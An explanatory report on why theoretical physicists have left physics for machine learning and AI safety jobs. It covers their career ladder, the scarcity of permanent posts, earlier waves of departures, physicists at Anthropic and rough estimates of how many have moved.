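# Why theoretical physicists moved into machine learning and AI safety, and how they fared

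## What do theoretical physicists do, and where do they go when they leave for AI?

Theoretical physicists use mathematics and computation to describe nature and work out what those descriptions predict. They then compare the predictions with what experimenters and astronomers measure. Since the mid-2010s, a number of theorists have left the field for artificial intelligence (AI). Some work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Others work at AI safety organisations, usually non-profits whose main work is preventing harm from advanced AI.

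Most of the work they move into is machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program's behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. Its main tool is the neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, or weights. The string theorist Michael Douglas (2021) explained the standard method to colleagues in *Physics and AI*. The network takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, applies a simple fixed operation such as replacing every negative number with zero, and repeats the last two steps several times. To train the network, which means finding good weights, the researcher defines a loss L that measures how wrong its outputs are on a set of examples. A computer starts with random weights W and repeatedly shifts them in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step replaces W with W − η∇L, where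 ∇L is the slope of the loss and η sets the size of the step.

### Three fields and a working day

High-energy theory is the theory of elementary particles, quantum fields, strings and quantum gravity. Its problems often begin with an odd measurement, and theorists can spend years on an effect that turns out not to exist. Symmetry's *Where do theories come from?* describes the work of Sophie Renner, a theorist at the European laboratory CERN, on the decays of B mesons, which are short-lived composite particles. Several experiments had found that certain decays produced slightly more electrons than muons, which are heavier copies of the electron. The accepted theory predicts equal numbers of each. Renner had to work out what new force or particle could cause the difference, and whether it might also explain strange results from other experiments with muons. In December 2022 LHCb, one of the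 experiments that had reported the imbalance, announced a new analysis in which it was gone.

Cosmologists study the universe as a whole, and one of their long-running problems is the nature of dark matter, which makes up about a fourth of the universe's energy, compared with four percent for all ordinary matter. A cosmologist who spoke to Grotto Network tests ideas about dark matter by assuming it behaves in a certain way, simulating how the universe would then look at each stage of its history, and comparing the resulting "movies" with collaborators' telescope observations. A theorist at UC San Diego wants to work in the other direction, inferring the quantum physics of the universe's first moments from maps of the sky, without calculating the predictions of one model after another.

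Condensed-matter theory deals with large numbers of interacting particles in solids, liquids and other materials. Its best-known problem is superconductivity. The University of Minnesota's *Condensed Matter Theoretical Physics* explains that the electrons and ions in a material interact only through the electric force, yet together they can behave in ways that simply adding up their separate behaviour wouldn't suggest. In a superconductor, they let current flow without resistance. Physicists call such collective behaviour emergence. According to the University of Cambridge's *What does TCM do?*, theorists usually start by building a mathematical model of one isolated phenomenon.

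The days look much alike across the three fields. *What Do Theorists Do at Work?* (2020), a post on the particle theory blog 4gravitons, lists doing short calculations on paper or a blackboard, doing long ones with algebra software, programming in Python, C++ or Fortran, reading, and walking down the hall to ask somebody a question. Flip Tanedo of UC Riverside told Symmetry that he calculates between eight and eleven in the morning, before his graduate students wake up. He changes one thing in a theory and pushes the theory until it fails. In Discover's *A Day in the Life*, the particle theorist JoAnne Hewett described an ordinary day in which she did email through lunch, discussed black holes with a long-term collaborator, and went home in mid-afternoon to stain the deck.

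Many physicists already program. In *Trends in Physics PhDs* (2021), a survey report from the American Institute of Physics, over half of new PhDs said that computer simulation or modelling was a major tool in their dissertation work, though that figure includes experimentalists. Theorists also change subject without much embarrassment. Shamit Kachru, a Stanford string theorist, told Stanford News (2019) that after three decades in physics he had begun sitting in on biologists' group meetings and taking biology students. He got the idea from meeting a physicist who had made the same switch.

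### The career ladder

US universities awarded 1,932 physics doctorates in 2024. The median recipient was 29.6 years old and had started graduate school 6.3 years earlier, according to *Physical sciences research doctorate recipients*, a table from NCSES, the US government's science statistics centre. AIP found that 37 percent of physics PhDs in the classes of 2017 and 2018 described their dissertation method as theoretical and 53 percent as experimental. If the theoretical share has held, the United States produces roughly 700 new theorists a year.

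The next step is the postdoc, a fixed-term research job that usually lasts two or three years. According to a fact sheet from the physics honour society Sigma Pi Sigma, a postdoc is typically a prerequisite for a faculty position, and 55 percent of new physics PhDs who stay in the United States take a temporary job of some kind. In high-energy theory, hiring follows one annual calendar. Since 2007 most institutions have agreed not to demand an answer from candidates before 7 January. Croon, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *The Postdoc Accord in Theoretical High Energy Physics*, analysed six years of entries on the Rumor Mill, a website where candidates post their offers. Of the 1,025 acceptances there, 90 percent had appeared within two weeks after the deadline. The site is incomplete, and people who accept late may be less likely to post. Even so, a postdoc whose contract is ending generally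 learns within a few weeks in winter whether they will have another job in the field, which may be on another continent.

After one to three postdocs, some theorists get a tenure-track post, a university job that becomes permanent if a review after some years goes well. They get it five to six years after the PhD on average, the collider physicist Saptaparna Bhattacharya reports in *Early Career Issues in Particle Physics* (2026), again using Rumor Mill data. *The Leaky Pipeline for Postdocs* (2018) found a similar average in astronomy, 4.9 years. The best figure for tenure itself covers academics in all fields. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), 85 percent of the sample got tenure between 6 and 14 years after the doctorate. Adding these numbers to the median age at the PhD puts a theorist's first tenure-track job at about age 35 and tenure somewhere between 36 and 44.

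Such averages suffer from survivorship bias because they count only theorists who got faculty jobs and leave out those who gave up, for example after a third postdoc. John Terning and Michael Dugan, who founded the first Rumor Mill, were both postdocs in theoretical particle physics at Boston University in 1994, and Dugan had been a postdoc for ten years. Dugan left research a year later, the magazine Physics Today reports, while Terning stayed and got a faculty job in 2001. Only Terning would count towards an average time to a faculty post. Regardless of how many permanent jobs there are, getting one takes so long that a theorist may face the decision to leave several times before the age of 40.

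### Earlier departures

Physicists have left the field in large numbers before. After the Second World War, and again after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the US government paid for a huge expansion of physics training. In 1962 the American Institute of Physics' placement service still had more jobs (514) than PhDs looking for work (449), according to Physics Today (2018). Then the Defense Department began to doubt the return on its campus research, the draft reached graduate students, and federal budgets shrank. By 1971 the same service had 1,053 job seekers and 53 jobs. In *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, the historian David Kaiser (2012) calculates that the yearly number of new physics PhDs fell 47 percent from its 1971 peak to 1980, compared with 8 percent across all fields.

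Where the surplus physicists went is harder to establish. The ex-physicist John McGowan, in Math Blog's *Invasion of the Physicists*, recalls a steady movement into computing and to Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm. Malcolm Duncan, a theorist who left for law school, recalls in AdjunctNation's *Malcolm Duncan and the New Laws of Physics* (2001) that earlier leavers became programmers at IBM. Both are recollections without counts. The placement figures measure how bad the job market was, but they don't count the people who left physics. The crash had a lasting effect on those who stayed, because temporary postdocs spread as a stopgap for physicists who needed work and departments that were short of money.

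The next wave of physicists went into finance. On 19 October 1993 the House of Representatives voted 264 to 159 against further funding for the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), a particle accelerator under construction in Texas. The project had already cost $2 billion, and its estimated total cost had risen from $4.4 billion to $11 billion. In *The legacy of the Superconducting Super Collider*, the statistician Stephen Blyth (2014) recalls two Harvard roommates, both PhD students in theoretical physics, who took jobs at a New York investment bank. Blyth followed them into finance. The "SSC generation", as he calls people like them, built the models that banks used to price derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an exchange rate or a bundle of mortgages.

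The name probably overstates the collider's role. *The Physics Job Market* (Kirby and Czujko, 1993), published less than two months after the vote, describes a market that had been worsening for several years because of the end of the Cold War, a long recession and layoffs at large companies. The field was already training far more PhDs than it could employ when the collider was cancelled. Not everyone enjoyed the new work. Blyth's roommates reported that derivatives seemed mathematically challenging, but Duncan said that most of the physicists he knew on Wall Street found the climate unstimulating.

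### Michael Douglas

Douglas worked on neural networks, then string theory, then finance. When he was choosing a graduate school in 1983, he was torn between fundamental physics and AI. The Nobel laureate C. N. Yang had warned him that hard times were coming in particle physics. Douglas says he went to Caltech to work with the physicist John Hopfield on Hopfield's new neural network model, thinking he could return to fundamental physics if its prospects improved.

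Hopfield's model shows why a physicist might have felt at home. It consists of N units, each with a value S of +1 or −1, and assigns every arrangement of them an energy

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of units and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between units i and j. Condensed-matter theorists already used this formula for spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet. To store a set of patterns, one sets each Jᵢⱼ to the sum, over the patterns, of the product SᵢSⱼ. Units that mostly agree in the stored patterns then have a positive link, and arrangements in which they agree have lower energy. Start the network from a damaged copy of a pattern, let the energy run downhill, and it settles close to the original. The method works as long as there are no more than about one pattern for every ten units.

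Douglas switched to string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, in the autumn of 1984, the year of a breakthrough in the field. He took his PhD in 1988 under John Schwarz, one of the two physicists behind the breakthrough. After a postdoctoral year in Chicago, he moved to Rutgers University to help start a new theory centre, according to a biography from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. He became a leading string theorist, and in 2008 the first permanent member of the Simons Center at Stony Brook University. In 2012 he left academia for Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund that trades on mathematical models, and did machine learning there until 2020. He then returned to university research at Harvard, where he works on machine learning for mathematics. In 2025 he became a principal investigator in a collaboration on the physics of learning, according to Harvard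 CMSA's *CMSA Researcher Mike Douglas named as PI for Simons Collaboration* (2025).

His route is unusual because he left physics at the most senior level and later came back. It also shows that physicists were moving between theoretical physics and neural networks some thirty years before the present migration.

### The destinations

Theorists who leave for AI today mostly join one of four kinds of employer. The first is the frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the largest models. Some teams there design and run the main training of a new model, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Others train the resulting model further so that it follows instructions, test it for dangerous abilities, or study what its internal parts compute, which is called interpretability. A researcher at one of these labs might propose a change to the training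 method, try it on small models, and check whether it still helps in larger ones.

Corporate research groups, such as Microsoft Research, belong to companies that earn most of their money from other products. Their researchers tend to have more freedom to choose questions and publish papers, and their job is the closest of the four to a university post without the teaching. Start-up jobs are the least like a university post, because a small company living on investors' money has to turn a method into something it can sell. A researcher there may spend the week preparing data, writing production code and talking to customers.

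AI safety organisations are mostly small too, and they often study models that other people have trained. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI systems can finish on their own. Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, designs safeguards meant to work even if a model acts against its users. Theorists can also work on AI safety at frontier labs, which have their own safety teams.

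The work in any of these places may involve less theory than a newcomer expects. Douglas told the string theorists in 2021 that "the vast bulk of ML [machine learning] research is practical." He meant writing efficient software, assembling datasets and tests, trying out network designs, and tuning settings to improve performance. A minority of researchers work on theoretical questions, such as why very large networks do well on examples they have never seen.

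### Who counts as a mover

A mover is someone with at least a PhD in theoretical physics who then takes a job mainly in machine learning or AI safety at one of these four kinds of employer. The definition excludes experimentalists, who have also gone into AI but whose training with detectors and large datasets prepares them differently. It also excludes theorists who use neural networks as a tool inside a physics department, and the much larger group of people who have any physics degree and work with AI. The American Institute of Physics has begun to survey that larger group. APS News' *AIP report* (2025) describes the survey as the first study to measure how far recent physics graduates use AI at work and help to build it, but such a survey provides little information about theorists in particular.

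Some well-known people fall outside this group. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hopfield, took ideas for his networks from the physics of heat, but his degrees are in psychology and artificial intelligence. According to 4gravitons, he avoided physics at school because the mathematics was too hard. Douglas counts as a forerunner because his machine learning job was at a hedge fund.

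Dario Amodei, the co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, is a borderline case. His Princeton doctorate is in physics, but his research was in biophysics. He recorded the electrical activity of networks of nerve cells and helped to model their collective behaviour with methods from statistical physics. The modelling is close to what condensed-matter theorists do, but the recording is experimental work, so he is not counted as a theorist. He is still relevant because he was a colleague and later an employer of several theorists who did move to AI.

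## How many have moved?

Nobody has counted the theorists who have moved into AI. Surveys of physics graduates cover a much larger group, company figures come from executives' remarks in interviews, and journalists have counted professors but not postdocs or students. Together, these figures suggest that roughly 200 to 1,100 theorists have moved since 2015, though the range is partly guesswork.

### Surveys of physics graduates

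The closest thing to official data comes from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), whose latest figures on AI cover people who graduated in the 2023–24 academic year. APS News reports that almost one in five of the physics PhDs who entered the workforce in 2024 worked in AI development, and two in five routinely used AI on the job. Among people with a bachelor's degree, one in twelve worked in AI development.

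AIP had answers from only 263 PhDs, so "almost one in five" means about 50 people. Even if the 263 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 14 to 24 percent. "AI development" is also a broad phrase. One respondent worked on computer vision for the semiconductor industry, and another trained image-recognition networks at a university and so had not left academia.

AIP's regular employment surveys are less useful here because they have no separate category for AI. *Physics Doctorates* (Mulvey, 2019) reports that about half of the PhDs in the classes of 2015 and 2016 took postdocs. For the classes of 2018 to 2022, Physics Today's *Business, STEM jobs offer strong starting salaries to new physics PhDs* (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters of new PhDs worked in computer software, data science, engineering or physics. A job at a frontier lab could fall under software,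 data science or engineering, depending on how the respondent described it.

These surveys also record only the first job after the degree. A theorist who does two postdocs and then joins OpenAI stays in AIP's data as a postdoc.

### Leaving particle physics before the AI boom

Many young physicists left research long before AI companies wanted them. *Physics acts as a careers stepping stone* (Camporesi, 2000) reported that almost 700 students had graduated in just over a decade from DELPHI, a CERN experiment that studied collisions between electrons and their antimatter counterparts, positrons. A survey of DELPHI students in 2000 found that half remained in an academic environment after graduation, and Camporesi (2004) reported that the findings differed little by nationality. If that proportion held for all 700, about 350 people from this one experiment left academia.

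DELPHI's students trained on a detector, so theorists may have left physics at a different rate. Still, the figure gives reason to doubt that AI caused every theorist at an AI company to leave physics, since some would have left anyway for a bank or a software company.

CERN later sought similar information for the Large Hadron Collider. In 2016 its management appointed a group to trace the careers of students who had completed theses there, according to CERN Courier's *Assessing CERN's impact on careers* (2019). CERN also has an alumni network, which had more than 6,300 members by September 2020. CERN Courier's *Growing the high-energy network* (2020) reports that most alumni remain in research. But people choose whether to join the network, so its membership is a poor guide to how many have left research.

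Experimentalists are easier to track because large experiments have lists of the students who have worked on them. Theorists usually work alone or in small groups, and no organisation has an equivalent list of them.

### Anthropic's physicists

The most specific company figures come from Anthropic. The earliest covers its first 15 or so employees. Two-thirds of them had physics PhDs, according to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister, which would be about ten people. Her remark is reported second-hand in *这届AI大佬，都是学物理的*, a Chinese article published by 钛媒体 in November 2026, which doesn't give the date or title of the original interview. It is consistent with what she told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, in March 2022, when Anthropic had about 35 staff. She said they included "former recovering physicists"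 but didn't say how many.

In August 2023, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said of the physicists at the company that "there might be 30 or 40 of them here". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked him, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, why so many of its founders and employees were physicists. Amodei replied that several founders had come from physics and had hired people they knew. The figure is first-hand, but he was estimating as he spoke.

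Physicists' share of Anthropic's staff was falling even as their number grew. In a February 2024 talk, published as Stanford eCorner's *'Helpful, Honest, Harmless' AI [Entire Talk]* (2024), Daniela Amodei said that the company had 350 people. It had between 100 and 150 when it developed constitutional AI, a method of training a model on a written set of principles. If it had between 100 and 350 staff in August 2023, physicists made up between 9 and 40 percent of them, compared with two-thirds at the start.

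The 30 or 40 were not necessarily all theorists. Amodei described the typical recruit to Patel as someone with "a Physics PhD or something", which could include an experimentalist or a biophysicist. A month later, in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), Midha, a venture investor, said that four of the seven founders had physics backgrounds. Amodei had named three to Patel: himself, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Kaplan had been a professor of theoretical physics and McCandlish had studied quantum gravity for his doctorate, but Amodei's own research was in biophysics, so only two of the three were clearly theorists.

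Anthropic probably has better figures than these. Amodei told Midha that the company had statistics on how its physicist hires had worked out, though he gave none. Its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, reports that about half the technical staff have PhDs and about half had no previous machine learning experience, but it doesn't break down the PhDs by subject.

### Professors at AI companies

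In 2026 The Atlantic made a rough count of current and former professors at four leading AI companies and found more than 80, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The article describes mathematicians, physicists, biologists and computer scientists moving into AI, but it doesn't break down the count by field. Theoretical physicists could be a handful of the 80 or a substantial minority.

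In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张 names four people who moved in 2026, citing the technology publication The Information. The article is mainly about computer science professors, but one of the four, Maissam Barkeshli, who joined Anthropic in July, is a condensed-matter theorist. Four prominent names are far too few to show what proportion of departing professors are theorists, although Barkeshli's inclusion shows how easily a theorist can be counted as a computer scientist.

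More importantly, counts of professors leave out anyone who moved before getting a faculty job, which is when most theorists have to decide whether to stay in the field.

### Why there is no census

Job titles reveal little about a person's training. When Anthropic confirmed that Holden Karnofsky was working on its safety planning, it described him only as "a member of the technical staff", according to Fortune (2025). A former string theorist who trains models could have the same title. Anyone counting theorists from a staff list would have to look up each person's doctorate and check whether the thesis was in theoretical physics.

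Journalists also use the word "physicist" loosely. An article in 钛媒体, whose title means roughly "This generation of AI bigwigs all studied physics", lists Kaplan and McCandlish, but also the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose physics degree is a bachelor's. A count based on such articles would be higher than a count of trained theorists.

Postdocs can leave physics almost unnoticed, because universities have little reason to announce where they go next. 钛媒体 reports that Yao Shunyu took a doctorate in theoretical physics at Stanford and began a postdoc at Berkeley in 2024. He left after two weeks to join Anthropic, and moved to Google DeepMind in September 2025. A survey of first jobs might have recorded him as a postdoc, an AI researcher or neither, depending on when it was taken. Adding the two companies' headcounts could count him twice if they were made in different years.

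Other people hold positions in both physics and AI. In October 2026 the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint a majority of the company's board. He remains on the Harvard faculty, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). People on sabbatical are harder to classify. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who go to AI labs on sabbatical to stay in industry, 张 reports. If he is right, a count that leaves out people on sabbatical will be too low.

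### A rough estimate

One way to estimate the total is to start with Anthropic and extend the estimate to other organisations. The calculation below covers trained theorists now at frontier labs, corporate research groups, start-ups and AI safety organisations.

| Step | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists at Anthropic, August 2023 | 30 | 40 | Amodei's estimate to Patel |
| Share who are theorists | 37% | 67% | Low: share of US physics PhDs with theoretical dissertations. High: two of the three founders Amodei named |
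| Theorists at Anthropic, August 2023 | 11 | 27 | The two rows above, multiplied |
| Theorists at all employers for each one at Anthropic | 3 | 10 | Guess |
| Growth from August 2023 to December 2026 | 2 times | 4 times | Guess. Physicists at Anthropic increased three- or fourfold between 2021 and August 2023 |
| Theorists at all employers, December 2026 | about 70 | about 1,100 | The three rows above, multiplied |

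The high figure is about 16 times the low one, and the biggest reason is the guess about other employers. Anthropic's founders recruited from their own circle of physicists, so its staff may not be typical of other employers. One reliable headcount from OpenAI or Google DeepMind would narrow the range more than a better figure for Anthropic.

The graduate surveys allow a second estimate. The United States produces roughly 700 new theorists a year. If they go into AI development as often as other physics PhDs, the class of 2024 supplied about 130. If that number rose evenly from zero in the class of 2015 and has stayed at 130 since 2024, the total by the end of 2026 would be about 900.

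Many of the 900 would be building AI at a chip company or in a university, so the share at the relevant kinds of employer could be as low as a tenth. The total also leaves out people who trained abroad or who left physics after a postdoc, and including them might double it. With that doubling, the range is from 180 people, if only a tenth of the 900 count, to 1,800, if all of them do.

The two ranges overlap between about 200 and 1,100. The true number could fall outside that overlap, because both calculations contain guesses and use the same 37 percent figure for the share of theorists. Still, a total in the hundreds seems more likely than one in the dozens or thousands.

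US universities have trained roughly 8,000 theorists since 2015. Even if 1,100 people had moved, all of them from this group, they would make up only about one in eight. The share could be much higher in a subfield such as string theory, or at a particular university, but these figures are not detailed enough to show this.

### How to get a real count

To count the moves properly, researchers would list people who completed theoretical physics doctorates, perhaps using thesis records, and find out where each was working two, five and ten years later. They would record each person's subfield, departure date and type of employer, and whether the person was on leave. Following everyone on the list would avoid survivorship bias, because people who tried AI and failed would remain in the data.

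Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin documented 211 departures of AI faculty from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Of those professors, 149 took industry jobs and 62 founded start-ups. The same approach would work for physics professors, who are easy to find by name. Counting postdocs would require something closer to the census-linked study of about 42,000 AI researchers that the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute has described.

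AIP could produce a partial answer sooner. It has asked earlier classes whether their dissertations were theoretical or experimental, and it now asks about AI work. Asking the same graduates both questions would show how many new theorists go straight into AI development. But the latest sample would probably include only about 100 theorists, so an estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. AIP would have to pool several years of graduates to get a useful figure, and it would still need to follow up later to count those who leave after a postdoc.

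## How scarce are permanent jobs in theoretical physics?

In a normal year, universities in the United States and Canada give a first tenure-track job to perhaps 10 to 20 high-energy theorists, while well over a hundred theorists around the world start a new postdoc. Both estimates come from the Rumor Mill, which lists postdoc offers and faculty searches, including each department's shortlist and who accepts the job. Its founders wanted students to see how few jobs there were before committing to the field.

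### Counting the hires

Erich Poppitz, a physicist at the University of Toronto, used the lists to count tenure-track hires for each year from 1994 to 2017. Peter Woit, a Columbia University mathematician and critic of string theory, put the number around 2002 at about 20 a year in his post *Latest from the Rumor Mill* (2012). After the financial crisis hit university budgets, Woit's *Particle Theory Job Market* reported only 9 hires for 2009, or 12 with three people whom Poppitz classed as cosmologists. Eight people had already accepted postdocs in Princeton that hiring season, almost enough to fill a year's permanent jobs across the United States and Canada. By 2012, Woit put the usual number at 10 to 15 a year.

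String theorists' share of hiring fell the most. In 1999 departments hired more string theorists than all other high-energy theorists combined, according to *Which String Theorists Are You Complaining About?*, a post on 4gravitons about Poppitz's chart. Their share began to fall in the mid-2000s and then varied between a tenth and a quarter. The post attributes this to fashion. String theory had exciting results in the late 1990s, and the United States later decided to prioritise neutrino experiments, which made it much easier for neutrino theorists to get hired. The blog's author sees similar pushes now for gravitational waves, quantum computing and AI.

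Some of the fall may come from how theorists were classified. Poppitz had to decide who counted as a string theorist, and he explained in a reply to Woit's post that he sometimes split one person between two categories. Many people who call themselves string theorists no longer work on strings. The 4gravitons blogger sorted the talks at the field's main annual conference and found that most used nothing unique to string theory. A young theorist from that community might therefore get a job but appear in the chart under another heading.

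The totals have smaller errors. Alexey Petrov, who got a faculty job in 2001, checked that year's list and found 31 openings and 21 first-time hires. Poppitz had counted 19 hires, and raised the figure to 20 after finding one omission. Petrov also knew of six particle theorists whose jobs had appeared on a separate site for nuclear physics, so the true number for 2001 may have been closer to 26. Openings are a poor substitute for hires. About a third of those Petrov found didn't produce a new faculty member, presumably because professors moved between universities or searches failed.

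Poppitz's series also leaves out some jobs altogether. Robert McNees, who replied to the same post, said that string theorists were finding posts at teaching colleges that never appear on the Rumor Mill, some with plenty of time for research. The string theorist Frederik Denef wrote that three postdocs from his group had got faculty jobs the previous year, in Alberta, Austin and Milan. The series is best read as a count of research jobs in two countries. It is a good guide to whether the market is improving or worsening, but it understates a theorist's chances of finding a permanent academic job somewhere.

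### The latest hiring rounds

The series stops at 2017. *Particle Physics Rumor Mill* (2026), the site's log of changes, shows that its statistics page last got new charts in September 2018. For particle physics as a whole, including experimentalists, Bhattacharya found a peak in 2016, a drop of about 26 percent in advertised jobs in the 2020–21 round, probably because of the pandemic, and a recovery afterwards. Theory hires were similarly volatile.

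The Rumor Mill still lists individual searches, and a single search can take most of a year. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, posted *Assistant Professor Theoretical Particle Physics* (2025), its advert for the 2026 round, in September 2025. The site had hiring news from Tennessee and Syracuse University the following June.

On 2 December 2026, the *Theoretical Particle Physics Jobs Rumor Mill* (2026) listed 12 searches for jobs starting in 2027. One had ended, with a theorist accepting an offer from the University of Texas at Austin. The hiring round had barely begun, so the count can't be compared directly with the 31 openings of 2001. Two of the searches had appeared that same day, and one had a deadline in January. The list also omits MIT, although MIT's *Postdoctoral Offerings* mentions a faculty search at the university's centre for theoretical physics. According to the site,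 its listings rely on rumours and their accuracy can't be guaranteed.

The 2026 and 2027 hiring rounds followed a shock to research funding. In May 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the physics research at US universities, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Harvard and several other universities had paused hiring that spring. Congress later rejected most of the cut, but a department that expects to lose grants may delay a hire even if it ends up keeping them. Estimating how many theory jobs were lost because of the uncertainty would require a complete count of the 2026 round and a comparison with the years before the pandemic.

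### Working out the odds

The simplest estimate of a theorist's chances is the number of jobs divided by the number of people who might want them. Croon and colleagues found 1,025 postdoc acceptances for 2018 to 2023, or about 171 a year. If as many postdocs end each year as begin, about 171 theorists a year finish a contract and need another job.

There is no equally good figure for new PhDs in high-energy theory. The US produces about 700 new theorists each year. If a fifth of them are in high-energy theory, which is a guess, that makes about 140.

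| Tenure-track hires in a year | Hires per 100 new PhDs | Hires per 100 postdocs ending a contract |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (as in 2009) | 6 | 5 |
| 12 (typical around 2012) | 9 | 7 |
| 20 (typical around 2002) | 14 | 12 |

The last column gives the chance in a single year. With 12 hires, a postdoc has about a 7 percent chance of getting a tenure-track job that year. If the chance were the same each time, someone who applied at the end of each of two postdocs would have about a 14 percent chance overall (1 − 0.93²), and a third attempt would raise it to about 20 percent. In practice, a few candidates are on every shortlist, so the others have worse odds than these.

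The results are rough because the calculation compares hires in two countries with postdocs all over the world, and combines hiring figures from one decade with postdoc figures from another. The first problem makes the odds look too low, since many of those postdocs will look for jobs in Europe or Asia. Some postdocs never post their offers, though, so there are more competitors than the calculation counts. *Postdoc Application Analysis*, a personal data project, puts the number of postdoc openings at only 80 to 100. One advert can lead to several hires, which might explain why the number of acceptances is so much higher. But if there were only 90 postdocs a year, the chances in the last column would nearly double.

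In a separate survey, a committee of HEPAP, the panel that advised the US government on high-energy physics, asked one person at each institution what had become of the young physicists there. Woit reports in *Where Do They Go?* that only 10 to 20 percent of graduate students ended up with permanent posts at institutions doing high-energy physics. That figure includes experimentalists and counts Woit, who has a permanent job in a mathematics department, as having left, but it is still close to the range in the table. The committee learned little about what the other 80 to 90 percent did next, because former colleagues lose touch with people within a few years.

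Postdocs also have to make these decisions quickly. In 2023 Croon and colleagues surveyed 588 high-energy theorists about the January deadline for accepting an offer, and three-quarters said they disliked the date or their institution couldn't work with it. Some wrote about visas, finding childcare and enrolling children in a new school. Astronomers use a mid-February deadline, so cosmologists applying in both fields often had to accept or refuse a particle theory job before hearing about astronomy jobs. The theorists have since moved their deadline to the end of January.

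### Why the shortage lasts

In a field that isn't growing, each professor needs to train only one future professor. Thomas Larsson, a reader of Woit's blog, argued that if an adviser produces ten PhDs over a career, nine will have to do something else. Peter Shor objected that many colleges that don't award PhDs employ physicists, and that industrial laboratories need physicists too. He guessed that a professor could train three or four without producing a surplus. Even if he is right, a professor who trains ten is producing more than twice as many as the field can use.

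New jobs come mostly from retirements, but a retirement doesn't guarantee a replacement. Woit explained that the university may keep the money, or the department may hire in another field. Prospects are much better for a theorist who already has a tenure-track job, because most such jobs in the United States lead to tenure, with a few exceptions such as Harvard.

Departments could shrink the surplus by training fewer people, but they have little reason to. In *HEP Theory Job Situation*, a 2020 post, Woit argues that a theory group with fewer students might also lose faculty positions. He would rather see groups spend their postdoc money on fewer, longer contracts. Postdocs would then move less often, but this would not create any permanent jobs.

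### What particle physicists think of their prospects

The best survey of opinion comes from Snowmass, a planning exercise in which US particle physicists discuss the future of their field. A team of early-career physicists spent more than a year designing the questions, which covered careers, working conditions and views of the science. The survey ran from 28 June to August 2021 and drew nearly 1,500 interactions, according to the *Report of the 2021 U.S. Community Study* (2023). Some of those interactions may not have been completed forms.

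*Summary Report of the Topical Group on Career Pipeline and Development* (Hogan, Karadzhinova-Ferrer and Malik, 2022) found that almost half of the participants had considered leaving academia. But participants most wanted a research job at a university or national laboratory, and they were least interested in business. Their most common reason for applying for a job, in academia or industry, was to continue doing research.

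Pay was a common complaint. *Snowmass Early Career* (2022) reports that 45.4 percent of PhD students and 39.6 percent of postdocs thought their salary was probably or definitely inadequate. The postdocs surveyed had chosen to stay in a badly paid job, so they may have minded the pay less than those who left.

The survey also asked what people had wanted to do when they started graduate school and what they wanted now. *Transforming U.S. Particle Physics Education* (2022) reports that quite a few graduate students had shifted their preference from academia towards industry. Few postdocs or senior researchers named industry, which the paper describes as expected because of survivorship bias. The survey in *Snowmass 2013 Young Physicists Science and Career Survey Report* (Anderson, Asaadi and colleagues, 2013) had the same difficulty, since only 74 of its 1,112 respondents had left for non-academic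 jobs.

These figures are evidence about the mood of the whole field. None of them separates theorists from experimentalists, who are far more numerous in particle physics and have different options because of their software and detector work. The mood among theorists may well be worse, since fewer places outside universities employ people to do particle theory.

### Machine learning jobs inside physics

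Malik, DeMuth and colleagues (2022), in *Broadening the scope of Education, Career and Open Science in HEP*, describe how hard it was for physicists to pursue machine learning within a physics department. Few departments taught the subject, and most wouldn't accept a thesis on it as physics. New institutes, including one that the National Science Foundation had set up for AI and fundamental physics, offered some postdoc and staff jobs. But senior colleagues often advised young researchers not to apply, warning that such jobs were "career death sentences" because a hiring committee might later decide that the candidate had spent three years on software instead of physics.

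The evidence behind the phrase is thin. Malik, DeMuth and colleagues acknowledge that it is mainly anecdotal and that nobody had collected statistics on the question. They were also thinking largely of people who write software for large experiments, so a theorist using neural networks to study string theory might have had a different reception.

Attitudes have probably softened since. Perimeter Institute, a theoretical physics centre in Canada, has advertised a tenure-track job in particle theory that lists machine learning among its additional areas of interest. Bhattacharya sorted particle physics job adverts by subject and put those involving AI in a catch-all category with everything that wasn't about colliders, dark matter or neutrinos. This suggests that such jobs exist but are still not common enough to have their own category.

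### Cosmology and condensed matter

Cosmologists have had an easier time than particle theorists, at least in some periods. *The 2001 Astronomy Job Market* (2001) estimates that there were about 250 new astronomy PhDs a year and about 70 permanent jobs. That is 28 jobs per 100 new PhDs, twice the best ratio in the table above. Departments wanted a particular specialty for 47.5 of that year's jobs (the half is in the original count), and 56 percent of these, or about 27, were for cosmologists. That is more than the total number of high-energy theorists Poppitz counted in 2001, though some of the 27 jobs were for observers.

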